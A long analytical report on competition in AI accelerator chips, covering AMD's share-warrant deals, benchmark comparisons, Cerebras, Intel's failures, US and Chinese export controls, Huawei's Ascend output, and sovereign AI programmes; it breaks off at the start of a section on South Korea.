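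Offering shares also suits the help AMD needs from OpenAI. OpenAI's engineers will find faults and tune software that later customers will use for free. AMD can't easily charge those customers for OpenAI's work, but its shareholders benefit if more of them buy its chips. A customer with a claim on AMD's shares benefits too, so it has a reason to help the platform succeed with other customers.

AMD's existing shareholders bear the cost. The company has about 1.64 billion shares, and issuing all 320 million to OpenAI and Meta would reduce their stake to 84%. They would be no worse off if the two deals raised AMD's total value by about 20%. AMD will issue the last shares only if its share price rises to more than three times its level before the OpenAI deal, so existing shareholders would have done very well by the time their stake fell that far.

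However, AMD's share price can rise for reasons unrelated to OpenAI's purchases. AMD's CPU sales are booming because AI agents use many ordinary processors, and the resulting rise in the share price makes the warrants, which act as a discount on its GPUs, more expensive for AMD. AMD revalues the warrants every quarter as its share price moves. The third-quarter revaluation produced a $1.1 billion charge, which AMD leaves out of its adjusted earnings, so those earnings omit part of the cost of its deals with the two customers.

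The warrants also make the orders weaker evidence that buyers prefer AMD's chips. Bob O'Donnell of Technalysis Research told Reuters that the incentives had probably influenced some of the sales, but that pent-up demand for a serious alternative to Nvidia was the larger factor. Microsoft and Oracle's use of Helios offers some support for that view, since neither company received comparable warrants.

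AMD has also begun to invest in its customers. It has promised to invest in Anthropic, and Dina (2026), in *AMD to invest $1bn in Meta as its Helios racks start running*, reports that it will buy $1 billion of new Meta shares, after Nvidia committed $3 billion. AMD can't outspend Nvidia, which may be why it offers its largest incentives in its own shares.

### AMD and Nvidia in the same tests

The best-known comparison of AI hardware is MLPerf, a set of tests from the industry consortium MLCommons. Each company runs the tests on its own machines, and its competitors can examine the results before publication. In the "closed" division, every company has to use the same model and reach the same accuracy. The scores don't account for price. Training is scored by the time needed to reach a set quality, and inference mainly by the number of tokens per second within limits on how long users wait.

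AMD first entered the MI300X in the MLPerf inference benchmark in August 2024. Eight of the chips produced about 23,500 tokens a second with Llama 2 70B, within 3% of eight Nvidia H100s. The MI300X's specifications gave it a third more arithmetic speed and almost 60% more memory speed than the H100, but nearly all of that advantage disappeared in this test.

AMD's first training results followed in June 2025. The company reported that its MI325X was up to 8% faster than Nvidia's H200 at fine-tuning Llama 2 70B (adjusting the finished model with a modest amount of new data). But Nvidia was already submitting results for Blackwell, the generation after the H200. In November 2025, eight of AMD's MI355X chips completed the same task in just over 10 minutes, compared with nearly 28 minutes for the MI300X.

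AMD's own results in the November round covered only that task and training an 8-billion-parameter model. Nvidia entered all seven tests, and trained a 405-billion-parameter model to the required quality in 10 minutes on more than 5,000 GPUs. These results, which all predate Helios, suggest that AMD is competitive within a server, but they provide almost no evidence about frontier training, where the network and the failure rate matter as much as the chip.

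SemiAnalysis runs the most detailed independent comparison of inference, now called InferenceX. It tests current open models on Nvidia and AMD hardware and repeats the tests as the software changes. The chip makers provide machines and help to tune the software, so the results reflect what each platform can do with expert attention. In February 2026 SemiAnalysis found AMD's MI355X competitive with Nvidia's B200 at running DeepSeek-R1 with 8-bit numbers, even when separate groups of chips processed the prompts and generated the answers. With faster 4-bit numbers, AMD fell well behind when several such techniques were combined. Nvidia's 72-GPU rack did much better on large models than either company's eight-GPU servers.

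SemiAnalysis also converts speed into cost. A chip that costs H dollars an hour to own and run, and produces R tokens a second, has a cost per million tokens of

1,000,000 × H / (3,600 × R).

Whether an Nvidia or AMD chip generates text at a lower cost depends on how fast each user wants it. For example, an Nvidia chip might cost $2.00 an hour and an AMD chip $1.50. Serving many users who accept slower responses, the Nvidia chip might produce 2,000 tokens a second in total and the AMD chip 1,600, for costs of 28 and 26 cents per million tokens. To give each user faster responses, the operator has to serve fewer people at once, and the totals could drop to 800 and 500 tokens a second. The costs would then rise to 69 cents for Nvidia and 83 cents for AMD. Both vendors can therefore truthfully claim the lowest cost per token, but at different speeds.

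### Why inference is easier to enter

Cost per token is a much simpler measure than any available for training. An inference customer can run its own model on two machines for a week and compare the bills, whereas testing frontier training requires a large cluster.

Inference also needs less software than training. To run a layer, the chip multiplies the inputs X by the weights W to get the outputs Y = XW. In training it must also work backwards from the error. If G describes how the error changes with each output, the chip calculates GWᵀ to pass the correction to the previous layer and XᵀG to adjust the weights. Training therefore takes three multiplications instead of one. Engineers also need backward versions of attention and the other operations, and code that updates the weights and averages corrections across thousands of chips. A small numerical fault during inference may spoil one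 answer, but during training it can enter the weights and affect every later step.

Users of a finished model don't need to know which chip runs it. They send and receive text over the internet, through interfaces that are nearly identical across many providers. A start-up can therefore buy and run its own hardware and sell tokens instead of chips. To switch, customers change a web address and a model name, without porting any software.

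### Cerebras and Taalas

Cerebras, a Californian company founded in the mid-2010s, competes on speed. Chip makers normally cut a silicon wafer into dozens of processors, but Cerebras makes almost the whole wafer into one chip about the size of a dinner plate. The current version, the WSE-3, has 44 gigabytes of memory spread among its 900,000 cores. It can read that memory at 21,000 terabytes a second, more than 6,000 times the rate of an H100.

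The advantage is greatest when a model writes an answer for one user, because the chip must read all the weights for every token. Llama 3.1 70B has 140 gigabytes of weights at 16 bits. Eight H100s can together read 26.8 terabytes a second, or at most about 190 passes through the weights. Cerebras reported 2,100 tokens a second with this model in October 2024. Cerebras used speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large one checks them together. GPUs can use the same technique, so the hardware accounts for only part of the elevenfold gap.

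The design's weakness is its limited memory. A model with a trillion weights at one byte each fills 23 Cerebras wafers, before counting the memory needed for conversations, while four of Nvidia's Rubin GPUs could hold the same weights. Cerebras therefore suits services whose users will pay extra for fast answers, such as coding assistants and agents that take many steps in a row, but is less attractive for cheap bulk work.

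In January 2026 OpenAI agreed to use 750 megawatts of Cerebras capacity, a deal worth more than $10 billion. Colliander puts OpenAI's commitment at $20 billion and reports that Cerebras, like AMD, gave OpenAI warrants. Cerebras had relied on a single buyer before. G42, a technology group in Abu Dhabi, provided 87% of its revenue in the first half of 2024. OpenAI's order is better evidence than G42's business of demand from leading developers, but it leaves Cerebras heavily dependent on one customer.

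Cerebras can also handle only the part of a job that suits its chips. In March 2026 Amazon announced a service in which its Trainium chips process the prompt and Cerebras systems generate the answer. A start-up that splits the work this way can do without the best chip for every task, but it relies on a larger partner for the rest.

Taalas has pursued speed further by building a model's weights permanently into the chip's circuits. Its first chip, introduced in February 2026, runs Llama 3.1 8B at about 17,000 tokens a second for one user. The chip can't switch to another model, so the owner has to buy new chips to use a better model. Taalas says it can turn a new model into a chip in about two months. That may be fast enough for a simple service that keeps the same model for a year, but leading developers replace their models more often.

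AMD has agreed to buy Taalas and expects to complete the deal by the end of 2026. Nvidia already sells chips based on Groq's technology, so both large merchant vendors are adding specialised inference hardware to their ranges. This is good for the start-ups' investors, but it leaves fewer independent companies that could grow into full competitors.

So far these openings have not visibly reduced Nvidia's share of inference. Nvidia says inference has overtaken training as the dominant workload, and its revenue has doubled in a year. If both are right, its inference sales are probably growing very fast. AMD's accelerator revenue grew more slowly, and specialised clouds still report demand almost entirely for Nvidia GPUs. None of this measures the share directly, because Nvidia doesn't divide its revenue by use and Google runs a lot of inference on chips that never appear in sales figures. The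 evidence fits a stable or rising Nvidia share among merchant vendors better than a falling one.

### Intel's attempts

Intel failed to build a large accelerator business, even though it had more money than AMD or any start-up, its own factories, and a relationship with nearly every company that owned a server. It spent $17.5 billion on research and development in 2022, more than twice as much as Nvidia, but most of that went into processors and manufacturing.

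| Product | What Intel did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Larrabee | Developed a graphics chip from many small CPU cores | Cancelled it as a graphics card, then reused the design for Xeon Phi |
| Xeon Phi | Sold it mainly for supercomputers from 2012 | Ended the line by 2020 |
| Nervana | Bought the AI chip start-up in 2016 | Stopped development in 2020 |
| Gaudi | Bought its maker, Habana Labs, for about $2 billion in 2019 | Missed its sales target for 2024 |
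| Data Center GPU Max | Built it for the Aurora supercomputer | Delivered it late and cancelled the planned successor |
| Falcon Shores | Planned to combine its GPU and Gaudi work | Kept it as an internal test chip in 2025 |

Intel's Gaudi 3 is the most instructive case because it looked competitive. In 2024 Intel offered eight of the chips with a baseboard for $125,000, or about $15,600 each, roughly half the usual price estimates for an H100. The chip had more memory than the H100 and a higher peak 16-bit speed. Intel hoped for $500 million of Gaudi sales that year, a tenth of what AMD earned from data-centre GPUs, but missed that target. Pat Gelsinger, then Intel's chief executive, blamed the change from Gaudi 2 to Gaudi 3 and software that was hard to use.

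Intel's manufacturing experience did little to help Gaudi 3, because TSMC made the chip. Intel's own advanced processes had fallen behind, so it had to compete with other chip designers for outside manufacturing capacity.

Intel's changes of design probably did more damage. Xeon Phi, Nervana, Gaudi and the GPU Max had different architectures, so customers could not reuse low-level code written for one on the next. Intel also let Nervana and Habana overlap, and later ran Gaudi alongside a separate line of GPUs. By 2024 prospective buyers knew that Intel planned to replace Gaudi 3 with Falcon Shores. Even at half the price of an H100, Gaudi 3 was a poor deal for anyone who expected to rewrite their software two years later.

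AMD also made mistakes, including years of weak software, but it kept to one line of GPUs and one programming platform. Work on its supercomputer chips therefore helped the MI300X, and work on the MI300X helped the MI355X. Some of this work will not carry over to the MI455X, which has a new instruction set, though most customers' PyTorch code should still run.

Intel has since chosen a narrower target. In October 2025 it announced Crescent Island, an inference GPU with 160 gigabytes of ordinary low-power memory instead of HBM, and planned to give customers samples in the second half of 2026. The cheaper memory avoids the HBM shortage, one of the industry's worst, but is much slower, so the chip is unlikely to compete for the fastest services. Intel also has a new reason to want Nvidia's systems to sell, because Nvidia agreed in September 2025 to buy $5 billion of Intel's shares and Intel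 will build CPUs that connect directly to Nvidia's GPUs.

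## China's accelerator makers under export controls

Unlike AMD and Intel, Chinese accelerator makers increasingly sell to customers who can't buy from Nvidia, because the US government limits what Nvidia may ship to China and the Chinese government limits what Chinese companies may import. Huang told the Associated Press that Nvidia had about 95% of the Chinese market before the US controls, according to *Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China* (2026). Nvidia's $130 billion revenue forecast for the quarter to January 2027 assumes no data-centre computing revenue from China, as Wraight (2026) reports in *Nvidia sales more than double to $115.8bn as Kress guides to $130bn*.

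### US controls on chips and chipmaking tools

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department began requiring licences to export advanced AI chips, and the machines that make them, to China. The chip rule set numerical limits, so Nvidia could design chips that stayed just within them.

The US Commerce Department measures a chip's processing power by its total processing performance (TPP), which is its speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. The department's 2022 rule covered a chip only if its TPP was at least 4,800 and it could exchange at least 600 gigabytes a second with other chips. Nvidia's A100 did 624 trillion 8-bit operations a second, for a TPP of 4,992, and its links ran at exactly 600 gigabytes a second. Nvidia cut the link speed to 400 gigabytes a second, kept the processing speed the same and sold the chip in China as the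 A800. It similarly slowed the H100's links to make the H800.

In October 2023 the US Commerce Department dropped its test for the speed of links between chips. The new rules banned sales of Nvidia's A800, H800 and L40S to China, the South China Morning Post reported. The limits also depended on a chip's size, and a large data-centre chip had to score below 2,400 for processing performance to escape them. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, scored 2,368.

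| Chip | TPP | Memory speed | Link speed | Legal sale to China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A800 | 4,992 | 2.0 TB/s | 400 GB/s | Until October 2023 |
| H800 | 15,832 | 3.35 TB/s | 400 GB/s | Until October 2023 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 4.0 TB/s | 900 GB/s | From 2024; only with a licence since April 2025 |
| H200 | 15,832 | 4.8 TB/s | 900 GB/s | Case-by-case licences since January 2026 |

The H20 has 15% of the H100's arithmetic speed but reads its memory about a fifth faster. This makes it poor for training but fairly good for generating answers, where memory speed is usually the limit.

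The controls on chipmaking tools have been steadier. The Netherlands and Japan added their own restrictions in 2023. These restrictions matter because the Dutch company ASML makes all the extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines that print the most advanced chips, which gives leading-edge lithography the maximum score of 10,000 on Akimitsu's concentration index. ASML has never been allowed to sell an EUV machine to China. In December 2024 the United States also restricted exports of HBM, and in January 2025 it told foundries to presume that an advanced chip from an unapproved designer was restricted.

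US policy on selling finished chips to China changed several times. The Trump administration stopped H20 sales in April 2025, then agreed to license them if Nvidia paid the government 15% of the revenue, according to The Star's *Huawei bypasses Nvidia AI chips in touting key breakthrough for China* (2025). Fortune (2025) reported that Nvidia had shipped nothing under the new licences by late August. In late 2025 President Trump said he would allow sales of the far more powerful H200, and in January 2026 the Commerce Department began to consider applications one by one. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) lists Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance among ten approved buyers and describes a 25% tariff, which the government collected by having the chips pass through the United States. The official in charge of export controls pressed his staff to approve sales faster,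 according to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

The direction changed again in November 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced a rule against a common way around the controls, in which Chinese companies rent chips in third countries. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), since 19 November a supplier has needed a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre worldwide that it knows will provide more than 12 million TPP to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. That is about 760 H100s or 330 B200s, which is enough for small customers but not for a laboratory training a large model. Data centres that already exceed the limit have 90 days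 to get a licence.

The same rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American companies there. The government cited the risk that buyers would pass the chips on. According to Koh, US authorities have been examining whether Megaspeed, a Singapore company, helped divert Nvidia chips to China.

Two days before the rule took effect, Kress told investors that Nvidia had stopped shipping licensed Hopper chips to China. She gave no reason and didn't say whether the halt was permanent.

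### Beijing's own limits

By then the Chinese government had become the larger obstacle to H200 sales. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) reports that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong in early November, while several large internet companies had each received only about 10,000. Officials had told companies in the summer that they could buy limited numbers for training, perhaps fewer than 200,000 in total, and should use Chinese processors for inference. According to Tom's Hardware, Beijing had also told companies to use their Nvidia chips only in operations abroad, an option that the American rule on remote access now restricts.

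Nvidia recorded $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper sales to China in the quarter to October. At $25,000 per GPU, the price implied by Huang's figures, that would be fewer than 100,000 chips. Most of the Hong Kong stock was therefore either sold in another quarter or not yet counted as sold, and Nvidia or its distributors may have to find other buyers for some of it.

Chinese companies still want Nvidia's products. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, worth more than $35 billion at list prices. These cards are weaker and comply with the controls. If Nvidia counts them outside data-centre computing, it could have large Chinese sales in a quarter for which it forecasts none. On the unofficial market, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan in October, about three times its price a year earlier. Servers with Blackwell chips, which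 Nvidia can't legally sell in China, cost more than 20 million yuan.

Beijing can also retaliate. China produces almost all of the world's gallium and refines most of its rare earths, and it has required export licences for gallium since 2023 and for several rare earths since 2025. Akimitsu's index for gallium is close to 9,800, so each country controls an input the other would struggle to replace. This helps explain why chips keep coming up in the two governments' trade negotiations.

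### How losing Nvidia helps domestic firms

A buyer that can't get Nvidia's chips must choose between a Chinese chip and no chip at all, so it will pay to port its software even if the Chinese chip is slower and no cheaper. Once it has done so, the cost of porting the software again discourages it from returning to Nvidia.

Guaranteed demand also pays for research. Cambricon, a Beijing chip company, shipped an estimated 116,000 accelerators in 2025, and Huawei shipped an estimated 812,000. If each had spent $1 billion on design, Cambricon would have to recover about $8,600 on each accelerator, and Huawei only about $1,200. Cambricon's revenue grew more than 4,300% in the first half of that year.

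Each round of export controls helped Nvidia's Chinese rivals by narrowing the gap between their products and the chips Nvidia could still sell in China. Gordon (2024) reported that Chinese buyers no longer saw those Nvidia chips as much better than cheaper domestic ones. Later that year, according to Silicon UK, Nvidia priced the H20 more than 10% below Huawei's Ascend 910B because of weak sales.

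Protection from competition leaves customers less able to switch suppliers over high prices or poor software. Huawei recently raised the price of its Ascend 950DT by 60%, citing a shortage of components.

### Market shares in cards and in computing power

Chinese buyers received about 4 million accelerator cards in 2025, of which Nvidia supplied 55%, Chinese companies 41% and AMD 4%. These figures come from btw.media, which does not name the analyst who compiled them. They include 812,000 cards from Huawei, just above the top of the range of estimates Epoch AI uses.

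Counting cards is particularly misleading in China, because the controls capped the speed of Nvidia's cards but not of Huawei's. Nvidia's H20 is equivalent to 0.15 of an H100, Huawei's older 910B to about 0.32, and Huawei's 910C, which joins two 910B processors in one package, to about 0.76.

| Supplier | Cards in 2025 | Share of cards | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 2.2 million | 55% | Up to about 330,000 |
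| Huawei | 812,000 | 20% | About 260,000 to 620,000 |

Nvidia's total is calculated as if every card were an H20. Because the H20 is just below the export limit, the total is a rough ceiling for legal sales of data-centre cards, but it leaves out smuggled chips. The low end of Huawei's range is for shipments of only the 910B, and the high end is for shipments of only the 910C. Huawei may therefore have supplied more computing power than Nvidia with little more than a third as many cards.

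The ranking changes again if the measure is memory speed. An H20 reads 4 terabytes a second and a 910C about 3.2, so if all 2.2 million Nvidia cards were H20s, they would have at least three times the memory speed of everything Huawei shipped. But Nvidia can't have sold that many H20s in 2025. It reported $4.6 billion of H20 revenue for the quarter to April and almost none for the next two quarters. At roughly $12,000 each, that is about 380,000 chips. The rest were presumably weaker cards or earlier stock, so Nvidia's position in China was probably worse than its 55% share suggests.

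Nvidia's position in China has weakened further in 2026. In June the Associated Press reported that Chinese companies led by Huawei were overtaking Nvidia in their home market (*Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall*, ABC News, 2026). *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* (Deng, 2026) described an expected further rise in the Chinese makers' share of AI servers. The H200s waiting in Hong Kong would change the totals considerably. Each is equivalent to one H100 in peak computing power, so together they roughly match the top of the range for Huawei's total 2025 shipments.

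### Huawei's chips and systems

Huawei, best known for telecoms equipment and phones, launched its Ascend accelerators in 2018. TSMC made them until US sanctions ended that arrangement in 2020, according to Caixin (2025). Huawei now depends mainly on the Chinese foundry SMIC.

| Chip | Available | Peak 8-bit speed (quadrillion operations a second) | Memory | Memory speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910C | 2025 | 1.5 | 128 GB | 3.2 TB/s |
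| Ascend 950PR | 2026 | 1 | 128 GB | 1.6 TB/s |
| Ascend 950DT | 2026 | 1 | 144 GB | 4.0 TB/s |
| Ascend 960 | 2027 | 2 | 288 GB | 9.6 TB/s |
| Nvidia H200 | 2024 | 2 | 141 GB | 4.8 TB/s |

The figures for the 950 and 960 come from plans Huawei published in September 2025. By this measure the 950 is slower than the 910C, although it supports newer 8-bit and 4-bit number formats that the older chip lacks. The 960 would match the arithmetic speed of an Nvidia chip about three years older and have twice its memory speed.

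Huawei has brought forward the launch of its 960 chip, which it first planned for the end of 2027. AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026) gives the new dates as the first quarter of 2027 for the 960DT and the third quarter for the 960PR. The 970 should follow in 2028.

#### More chips and more power

Huawei makes up for weaker chips by linking more of them, a strategy its rotating chairman, Eric Xu, described in Caixin's *Huawei Bets on Chip Clusters to Rival Nvidia* (2025). Its Atlas 900 system links 384 of its 910C chips and does about 300 quadrillion 16-bit operations a second, compared with about 180 quadrillion for Nvidia's 72-GPU Blackwell rack. The Atlas 900 also has more than three times as much memory as the Nvidia rack.

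SemiAnalysis estimated in April 2025 that the Atlas 900 draws 559 kilowatts and the Nvidia rack draws 145 kilowatts. Huawei's system therefore uses 3.9 times the power for 1.7 times the arithmetic, or about 2.3 times as much energy per operation. Some of the extra power goes to its network. Nvidia connects the GPUs in one rack with copper cables, but Huawei's system fills 16 racks and needs nearly 7,000 optical modules, which convert electrical signals to light and back.

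The extra electricity costs less than these ratios suggest. Enough Nvidia racks to match the Atlas 900's arithmetic throughput would draw about 240 kilowatts, roughly 320 kilowatts less than Huawei's system. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, the difference costs about $220,000 a year, while the system itself costs about $8 million, according to press reports. A Chinese buyer with access to enough power can afford this. The extra power draw would matter much more where the grid limits how many chips a data centre can run.

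Huawei's larger systems compare well with Nvidia's because they use many more chips. Xu said that the Atlas 950 would have 6.7 times the computing power of Nvidia's NVL144 (zhangxinyue, 2025). The Atlas 950 links 8,192 chips, while the NVL144, now sold as the Vera Rubin NVL72, has 72 GPUs. Each Huawei chip would therefore have about a seventeenth of the computing power of each Nvidia GPU.

Huawei had shipped more than 1,000 of its linked systems to over 370 customers by September 2026. It did not name the customers or say how many chips the systems contained. If each had 384 chips, the total would be close to 400,000, but some systems are probably smaller. Huawei also says its network can join up to a million processors, but this describes the design, not an existing cluster.

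#### CANN

CANN is Huawei's counterpart to CUDA. Huawei opened CANN's source code in August 2025, so outside programmers can now fix faults themselves. Huawei reports 5,270 monthly active developers for its AI chips. Nvidia reports millions of developers, though that isn't a monthly count.

DeepSeek, the Chinese AI laboratory, may be Huawei's most useful partner. The two companies plan to jointly develop programming tools for Ascend, according to Koh. A laboratory that trains and serves large models finds faults that small test programs miss, and other Ascend customers benefit when Huawei fixes them. OpenAI may help AMD in the same way, but AMD had to offer it the right to acquire a large number of AMD shares.

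Guo Ping, who chairs Huawei's supervisory board, told new employees that the company's goal in computing is to become Nvidia, and that fast technical change may weaken advantages such as CUDA (summarised in Zhou 2026, *Huawei's Big Bets on Becoming Nvidia*). AI coding agents lend some support to Guo's view about CUDA, but they need chips for testing, and Huawei's customers already want more chips than it can make.

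### The other Chinese makers

Alibaba's chip subsidiary, T-Head, shipped 265,000 cards in 2025, according to btw.media, more than any other Chinese company except Huawei. Like Google and Amazon, Alibaba can put its chips straight into its own cloud. Baidu's chip company, Kunlunxin, shipped about 116,000 and similarly has Baidu as its first customer, for search and AI services. Baidu said in 2025 that it had built a cluster of 30,000 Kunlunxin chips.

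Cambricon also shipped about 116,000 cards but has no parent company to buy them, so it depends more on orders from the large internet companies. Its growth is therefore better evidence of demand for Chinese chips than T-Head's or Kunlunxin's.

Several makers of general-purpose GPUs have raised money from enthusiastic investors. Moore Threads listed in Shanghai in December 2025, and its share price rose more than fivefold on the first day. MetaX followed within two weeks, and Biren and Iluvatar CoreX listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. These companies ship far fewer chips than Huawei. All of them need advanced manufacturing capacity, and US sanctions bar Moore Threads and Biren, among others, from buying it from TSMC.

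### Manufacturing limits

Without EUV machines, SMIC prints its finest patterns with older equipment in several passes. Each pass adds cost and another chance of error, so fewer chips work. The Financial Times reported in February 2025 that about 40% of Huawei's newest Ascend processors worked, up from 20% a year earlier.

The yield, the percentage of processors on a wafer that work, directly affects output. An Ascend 910B processor measures about 665 square millimetres, and roughly 80 fit on a standard wafer. At a 20% yield, a wafer provides 16 working processors, enough for eight 910C chips, which use two each. At 40%, the same machines produce enough for 16 chips per wafer. SMIC can therefore increase output considerably by improving its yield, even if the controls stop it from buying better tools, but it gains less from each further improvement.

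Published estimates of Huawei's output differ widely, partly because they count different things.

| Estimate | Source | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| No more than 200,000 in 2025 | US export-control chief, to Congress | Chips that Huawei could make |
| 812,000 in 2025 | btw.media | Cards shipped |
| Up to 1.6 million in 2026 | Bloomberg, on Huawei's plans | Processors, of which a 910C needs two |
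| 250,000 to 300,000 in 2026 | SemiAnalysis | 910C chips that Chinese-made HBM could supply |

Stockpiles explain some of the difference between the first two figures. TSMC made more than 2 million Ascend processors for companies that passed them to Huawei, according to the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute. Huawei could package and sell these in 2025 even if SMIC made few. The American official was also defending the controls, which gave him a reason to cite a low figure.

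Memory may be the tighter limit. None of the three big foreign HBM makers can sell its latest products to Huawei. SemiAnalysis estimated in 2025 that Huawei had stockpiled about 13 million HBM stacks before the controls, enough for about 1.6 million 910C chips at eight stacks each. SemiAnalysis expected CXMT, China's leading maker of computer memory, to produce about 2 million stacks in 2026, enough for only 250,000 chips. If both estimates are right, Huawei can sell several times as many chips as Chinese memory production would allow, but only until the stockpile runs out.

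The Ascend 950 chips are the first to use memory that Huawei designed itself, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). Huawei has said little about how much of this memory Chinese factories can produce. The 60% price rise, which Huawei blamed on component supply, suggests that the factories can't yet produce enough.

### Which models Chinese companies trained on Chinese chips

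The clearest published example of large-scale training on Chinese chips is Huawei's Pangu Ultra, a language model with 135 billion weights. Huawei trained it on 13.2 trillion tokens of text using 8,192 Ascend chips. At six operations per weight per token, that is about 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations. Huawei reported that the chips ran at more than half of their peak speed, so the run would have taken around three months on the 910B. It later trained a 718-billion-weight model on about 6,000 chips. These runs show that Ascend chips can train large models, though Huawei's own engineers know the hardware far better than a customer would.

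Others have followed on a smaller scale. China Telecom used Ascend chips to train its TeleChat2 language model, and the Beijing laboratory Zhipu used them to train GLM-Image, an image generator released in January 2026. Baidu used more than 5,000 Kunlunxin chips to train models that read images and documents. None of these models was among the leading ones of its time, and most of the developers either sell Chinese chips or are state-owned.

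DeepSeek's experience is less encouraging. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that the company had tried to train a new model on Ascend chips, with Huawei's engineers on site, but could not complete a successful run. It went back to Nvidia chips for training and kept Ascend for inference. DeepSeek has since adapted its models to Huawei's chips and plans to install at least 160,000 of the 950DT in Inner Mongolia, for inference rather than training. The order is large for Huawei, but it is equivalent to about 80,000 H100s, roughly an eighth of the Trainium2 capacity Amazon has built for Anthropic.

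The Straits Times reports that leading Chinese laboratories still trained largely on Nvidia chips as of September 2026. Part of the reason is that Chinese chips are weaker, so a training cluster needs more of them and has more failures, each of which can interrupt the run. If each chip fails once every five years on average, a cluster of 10,000 chips has a failure about every four and a half hours, while a cluster of 30,000 has one about every hour and a half.

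### Do the controls hold China back or build a rival?

Huang has long argued that the controls help Huawei most. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in April that conceding the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Nvidia has an interest in this view, since China once supplied up to a quarter of its data-centre revenue. Supporters of the controls want to deny Chinese laboratories computing power while American ones are ahead.

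Export controls can hold back Chinese laboratories and help Chinese chip makers at the same time. The laboratories clearly lack computing power, since they pay triple for H200 servers and order weakened graphics cards by the million. Chinese chip makers have clearly gained sales. People disagree about how much those sales will matter later, and whether Chinese companies would have made them without the controls.

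The evidence on the second point is mixed. China was funding its own chip industry years before 2022, and Huawei and Cambricon already made accelerators. When the United States allowed exports of the H200, Beijing held most of the chips in Hong Kong, so ending the controls would probably not restore Nvidia's 95% share. But Beijing learned from the controls that Washington could cut off supply at any time. If China had never lost access to Nvidia's chips, it might have protected Huawei much less.

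Banning Nvidia's chips gives Huawei customers, but banning EUV machines and HBM limits how many it can serve. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) expect Huawei to produce about 1/25 as much total computing power as Nvidia. They think Huawei will improve a great deal by 2030 but is unlikely to catch up, because the controls restrict its most important ways to grow. Much of the gap is in volume, which Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, left out when he said its chips were only one generation behind (TechCentral, *Huawei bets on brains over brawn in AI chip race*).

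Huawei would need years to close a 25-fold gap with Nvidia in yearly output of computing power. If Huawei's output tripled every year and Nvidia's grew 2.5 times, catching up would take about 18 years, or eight if Nvidia's only doubled. However, Huawei doesn't have to match Nvidia's global output to replace it in China. Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, and Huawei's output is equivalent to 4% of Nvidia's.

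So far, export controls on chipmaking tools have slowed Huawei more than controls on chips have helped it, at least in total computing power. The argument that the controls have backfired is stronger for software, where progress depends on users rather than EUV machines. If Chinese engineers make Huawei's CANN software reliable, Nvidia will find it harder to win them back, even with a much better chip.

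There is little sign yet that Huawei will export enough chips to rival Nvidia outside China. It leads a Beijing-backed campaign to sell Chinese AI technology abroad and has explored sales in Malaysia and Egypt. In 2025 Bloomberg reported that Huawei had offered a few thousand older Ascend chips to buyers in the Gulf and Thailand, but no deals are known. US officials also warned that year that using Ascend chips anywhere might break American rules. Huawei can't meet demand at home, so exports leave fewer chips for Chinese customers. The November rule may still help it find buyers abroad, because many companies in Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia now need an American licence to get Nvidia's best chips.

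## Domestic accelerators in Europe, Japan, South Korea and India

Chinese chip makers have a large home market that Nvidia can barely enter. Governments in Europe, Japan, South Korea and India don't keep Nvidia out, so local chip companies have to compete with it for every customer, often including their own government. To sustain an accelerator without that protection, a country needs enough buyers to pay for a new design every two years or so, and a manufacturer willing to make it.

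### What "sovereign" can mean

Governments use "sovereign AI" to mean at least four things: domestic data centres, chip design, chip manufacturing and software. Each protects against a different danger. A domestic data centre keeps data under local law, but its owner may still buy every chip abroad. Designing chips domestically reduces a country's exposure to Nvidia's prices and delivery schedule. Domestic manufacturing helps if war or a blockade cuts off chip supplies from Taiwan. Control of the low-level software lets local engineers fix faults without waiting for a foreign supplier.

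| System | Data centre | Chip design | Manufacturing | Low-level software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JUPITER supercomputer | Germany | Nvidia | TSMC, Taiwan | Nvidia |
| FuriosaAI's RNGD at LG | South Korea | South Korea | TSMC, Taiwan | FuriosaAI |
| Rebellions' ATOM at a Korean company | South Korea | South Korea | Samsung, South Korea | Rebellions |

Even the last row doesn't represent full independence, because Samsung's most advanced production lines use Dutch lithography machines and American equipment. The US government also claims authority over some foreign-made chips that depend on American technology.

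Most national programmes fund data centres equipped with Nvidia hardware, not the development of domestic chips. In 2025 the South Korean government committed 1.46 trillion won, a little over $1 billion, to about 13,000 Nvidia GPUs for Korean researchers and companies. That October Nvidia announced plans to supply more than 260,000 GPUs to the country, up to 50,000 of them for government projects. Germany's JUPITER supercomputer, which opened in September 2025, has about 24,000 Nvidia chips. Its budget of roughly €500 million, shared by the EU and Germany, includes several years of operation.

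### South Korea

South Korea has the best conditions for a domestic accelerator outside the United States and China. SK Hynix and Samsung make most of the world's HBM, and Samsung also runs an advanced foundry. South Korea also has AI developers who could use the chips. *Backed by Samsung, SK Hynix, and the Korean government, Rebellions CEO Sunghyun* (Gordon, 2026) cites a Stanford count of eight notable Korean AI models, compared with 35 from China and 59 from the United States.

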